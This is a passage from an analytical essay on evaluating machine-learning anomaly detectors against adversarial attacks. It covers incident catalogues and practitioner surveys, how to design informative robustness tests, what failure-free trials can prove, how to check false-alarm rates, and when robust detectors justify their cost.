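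The catalogue also includes cases that weren't real attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that the catalogue draws on both real cases and demonstrations by red teams, testers who act as attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world cases, mostly from this catalogue, and found that many lacked a malicious attacker or took place in an academic setting. The AI Incident Database relies on media reports, so it would miss an evasion that no journalist heard about.

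Surveys can reveal incidents that never became public. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. Of the rest, six described data breaches, four described other security incidents, and nine gave answers too vague to classify.

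Three of the five attacks were evasion and two were poisoning. In one poisoning case, workers who felt threatened by automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Two of the evasion cases involved image recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Without those two cases, the share falls to 2.2%. If all five are counted and the nine vague answers were attacks on machine learning too, it rises to about 10%. The survey had no question about when the incidents happened, so it can't provide an annual rate.

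Respondents can only report attacks they noticed. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect attacks on machine learning systems. Interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of semi-automated fraud against such systems. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) claims that attacks are much more common than many practitioners realise, but cites earlier work and offers no new count.

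A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), collected responses from 271 practitioners on what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% reported the access needed for white-box evasion, whereas 34.6% reported enough for black-box evasion. Many of the black-box attacks the paper compared needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set their query limit in that range, but about 29% allowed at least 100 queries, which is enough for an attack that needs 100.

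These figures cover all kinds of AI systems and count only the access that practitioners knew they had given. An intruder who has already broken into a water plant's network would have more access than that. The records and surveys are good evidence that simple evasion happens, but weak evidence of how often. So it makes sense for a required test to start with simple, low-effort attacks and use gradient attacks to check the worst case.

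### What makes a robustness test informative

A test needs a threat model precise enough for someone else to repeat the test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, give a useful example for forecasting models, which some detectors use to calculate anomaly scores. They specify the attacker's goal and knowledge, and limit both how many time steps the attacker may alter and how far each reading may move. These two limits suit sensor data better than a single limit on the total change.

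However, their size limit is a constant multiplied by the variance of the readings, so it depends on the units. If an engineer records a water level in millimetres instead of metres, the readings grow by a factor of 1,000 and their variance by a factor of a million. The permitted change is then 1,000 times larger relative to the readings, unless the engineer first puts the data on a common scale. A limit based on the standard deviation would avoid this problem.

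The attack also has to suit the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that tailored attacks circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. A supplier who chooses the attack can easily choose a weak one, perhaps without meaning to. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found in *AttackBench* that researchers compare attacks using different settings and numbers of calls to the model, which can unfairly favour one attack. It would be better for someone independent of the supplier to choose the attack, with a fixed budget of calls to the model.

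Tests should include only changes that an attacker could make and that would still serve the attacker's purpose. A phishing page, for example, has to fool people as well as the detector. In the 2024 phishing study, which had 470 participants, typos often got a page past the detector, but people noticed them more easily than other changes. Replacing the whole background fooled both the detector and the participants, although it was a far larger change than most image experiments allow.

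Measuring recall under attack at a fixed false-alarm rate requires many normal events. Testers need about 100 false alarms to estimate the rate to within 20%. At a rate of 0.001, they need about 100,000 normal events, separate from those used to set the threshold.

A robust model should also have to compete with simpler controls. Facebook's spam filter, one of Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies, has several layers, and the first ones block attacks at scale, such as repeated queries. An attacker has to get past all of them, so a test of one model in isolation can overstate the danger. Suppose an ordinary detector catches 10% of attacks and an independent check, such as a second sensor, catches 45%. Together they catch

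0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505

or about half. A robust detector that caught half of all attacks by itself would do no better, and might miss more ordinary faults. The check has to be truly independent, however, because an attacker who knows about both will try to evade both.

Flawed data can make the results of even a well-designed attack unreliable. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) looked for ten common errors in 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. One of these errors is data snooping, in which a model benefits from information it wouldn't have once deployed. The random split of rows in the SWaT contamination study is an example.

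Time-series benchmarks have problems of their own. Wu and Keogh (2021), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress*, found mislabelled data and many anomalies so obvious that one line of code could find them. Point adjustment, which needs only one flagged step per anomaly, makes matters worse. A detector that raises alarms at random on 1% of time steps would flag at least one step of a 300-step anomaly with probability

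1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A detector that ignores the data could still have a point-adjusted recall of about 95%. Testers can expose this problem by scoring a random detector and a one-line rule on the same benchmark.

### What n trials without a failure can prove

Suppose a tester tries n random attacks and the detector catches all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p for which that chance is still at least 5% is

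p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. (The two-sided intervals given earlier for alarm drills are slightly wider, at about 3.7/n.)

The bound applies only if future attacks resemble random draws from the same set as the trials. Suppose one in 100,000 of the changes available to an attacker would evade the detector. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 random trials include none of them, and the tester's claim of a failure rate below 0.3% would be true. But an attacker with a copy of the detector could try 300,000 random changes and have a 95% chance of finding one that works. If that change works repeatedly, the failure rate against this attacker is close to 100%.

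A guided search usually needs far fewer attempts than random testing to find a failure. *ATLAS-AL* (2026), which isn't part of MITRE's catalogue, describes a search method that found failures within a fixed query budget in every reported setting, including adversarially trained image classifiers. Running more random trials is therefore of little use to a tester when the attacker will be searching.

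An attacker who has to practise on the live system is at a large disadvantage. In the example, 100 random attempts together have only a 0.1% chance of finding a successful change, and the failed attempts would raise alarms. Keeping the detector secret and limiting queries could therefore help as much as improving the model.

For attackers who search for inputs that evade the detector, a more useful result is how many queries, how much money and how many working hours the strongest known attack needed. Few researchers report this. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of them gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

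### How to test an uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty estimate is easier to test than adversarial robustness in one respect, because normal data aren't chosen to defeat the detector. If a supplier promises a false-alarm rate of 1%, an operator can check it by counting the false alarms. With 10,000 normal readings a week, the operator should expect about 100, and usually between 80 and 120 if the readings are independent.

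Alarms tend to come in runs, though, which makes the count less reliable. If each disturbance causes ten false alarms, the expected 100 come from only ten disturbances, and the usual range widens to roughly 40 to 160. A single week with 150 false alarms would then be weak evidence against the supplier's promise, but several in a row would be strong evidence. A yearly average could hide a bad month, so the operator should look at how the rate changes over time.

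The operator should also check the rate within subgroups, such as older patients or a particular model of sensor. If 20 subgroups each have an independent 5% chance of looking bad by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Choosing the important subgroups before the trial reduces this problem and prevents a supplier from reporting only the ones that look good.

Investigators can gather much of this evidence in a silent trial, in which the detector runs on live data but staff don't see its alarms. The existing alarms stay on, and investigators later compare the detector's alarms with what happened. This makes it easier to tell which alarms were correct, because once a hospital's detector is in use, a nurse may respond to an alarm and prevent the emergency, making a correct alarm look false.

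Silent trials are less informative about attackers. Fraudsters have no reason to adapt to a detector that doesn't block anything, so a bank could get excellent results in a three-month trial and much worse ones soon after launch. The bank would have to keep measuring the detector's performance after it goes live.

Calibrated probabilities may still not help staff choose which alarms to check first. If 10% of alarms are real, a system that gives every alarm a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't rank them. Suppose a team gets 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are real, and has time to check 300. If the team picks at random, it will find about 30 real ones. If the probabilities put 60 of the real ones in the top 300, the team can find twice as many in the same time.

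The team finds the extra 30 only if it uses the probabilities. An operator can test this by showing the team the probabilities on some shifts, chosen at random, and only the alarms on the others, then comparing how many real anomalies the team found and how long it spent on false alarms. If the results are the same, there is little reason to require the probabilities, however well calibrated they are.

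### When robustness is worth its cost

Suppose a plant can replace its detector with a robust one that raises recall under attack from 0.1 to 0.5 but lowers recall on ordinary incidents, such as leaks and broken pumps, by 0.05. Each missed attack costs €5 million. The plant has four ordinary incidents a year, and each one the detector misses costs €1 million.

For each attack, the robust detector saves an average of 0.4 × €5 million = €2 million. Each year, it loses 4 × 0.05 × €1 million = €200,000 on ordinary incidents. If there are λ attacks a year, the change pays when

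2,000,000λ > 200,000

that is, when λ is above 0.1, or one attack every ten years.

This assumes that nothing else changes. If the robust detector raises 20 more false alarms a day and each costs €20 to check, the annual cost rises by €146,000 and the break-even frequency rises to about 0.17. Attackers may also switch to other methods. If half of the attackers the robust detector would have stopped do the same damage another way, such as by physically breaking a pump, the saving halves and the original break-even frequency doubles to 0.2.

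| Change to the example | Attacks a year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 20 more false alarms a day | 0.17 |
| Half of the stopped attackers succeed another way | 0.2 |
| Recall under attack rises only to 0.2 | 0.4 |
| An attack costs €50 million | 0.01 |

A plant's own history is unlikely to settle whether the true frequency is above 0.1 attacks a year. If the plant has had no attacks in ten years, the same reasoning as for n trials gives an upper limit of about 3/10, or 0.3 a year. One attack in ten years gives a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.56 a year. Both ranges include 0.1, so neither record would show whether a robust detector is worth the money.

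Plants could pool their records. Thirty years without an attack, or one year at each of 30 similar plants, would bring the upper limit down to 0.1. But if operators recognise only one attack in ten, reaching that limit would take 300 plant-years. The owner would probably notice a loss of €5 million, but might blame it on a faulty pump. Investigating every large loss for signs of tampering would improve the estimate and cost less than replacing every detector.

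Even a well-measured attack frequency wouldn't necessarily justify a legal requirement, because an owner who bears the whole loss already has a reason to buy the better detector. The case is stronger if other people bear some of the loss. Suppose the plant's owner pays only €1 million of the €5 million and its customers pay the rest. The owner would break even at 0.5 attacks a year, but society as a whole would break even at 0.1. If the true frequency is between the two, a requirement would be worthwhile even though the owner wouldn't buy the detector voluntarily.

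### Precaution against extreme losses

If an attack could cause €5 billion of damage, the break-even frequency in the original example falls to 0.0001, or one attack in 10,000 years. Nobody could show that attacks are rarer than that, since it would take about 30,000 plant-years without an attack. The first evidence could also be the disaster itself. These are reasonable arguments for acting before anyone has documented an attack, especially if the damage would be irreversible.

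The argument still depends on evidence that the defence works. If the defence improves recall only against a method that no attacker would use, it prevents none of the potential loss, however large. A relief valve or a manual shut-off might limit the damage from both attacks and accidents, and an engineer could test either one without knowing how often attacks happen.

Precaution can also count against robustness if the robust detector misses more ordinary incidents. Suppose one in 100 of those missed incidents could also cause €5 billion of damage. The robust detector would then lose about €10 million a year on ordinary incidents instead of €200,000, and the break-even frequency would rise from one attack in 10,000 years to about one in 200. If every missed ordinary incident were as costly as a missed attack, the size of the loss would cancel out, and the robust detector would pay off only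 if attacks happened more than once every two years.
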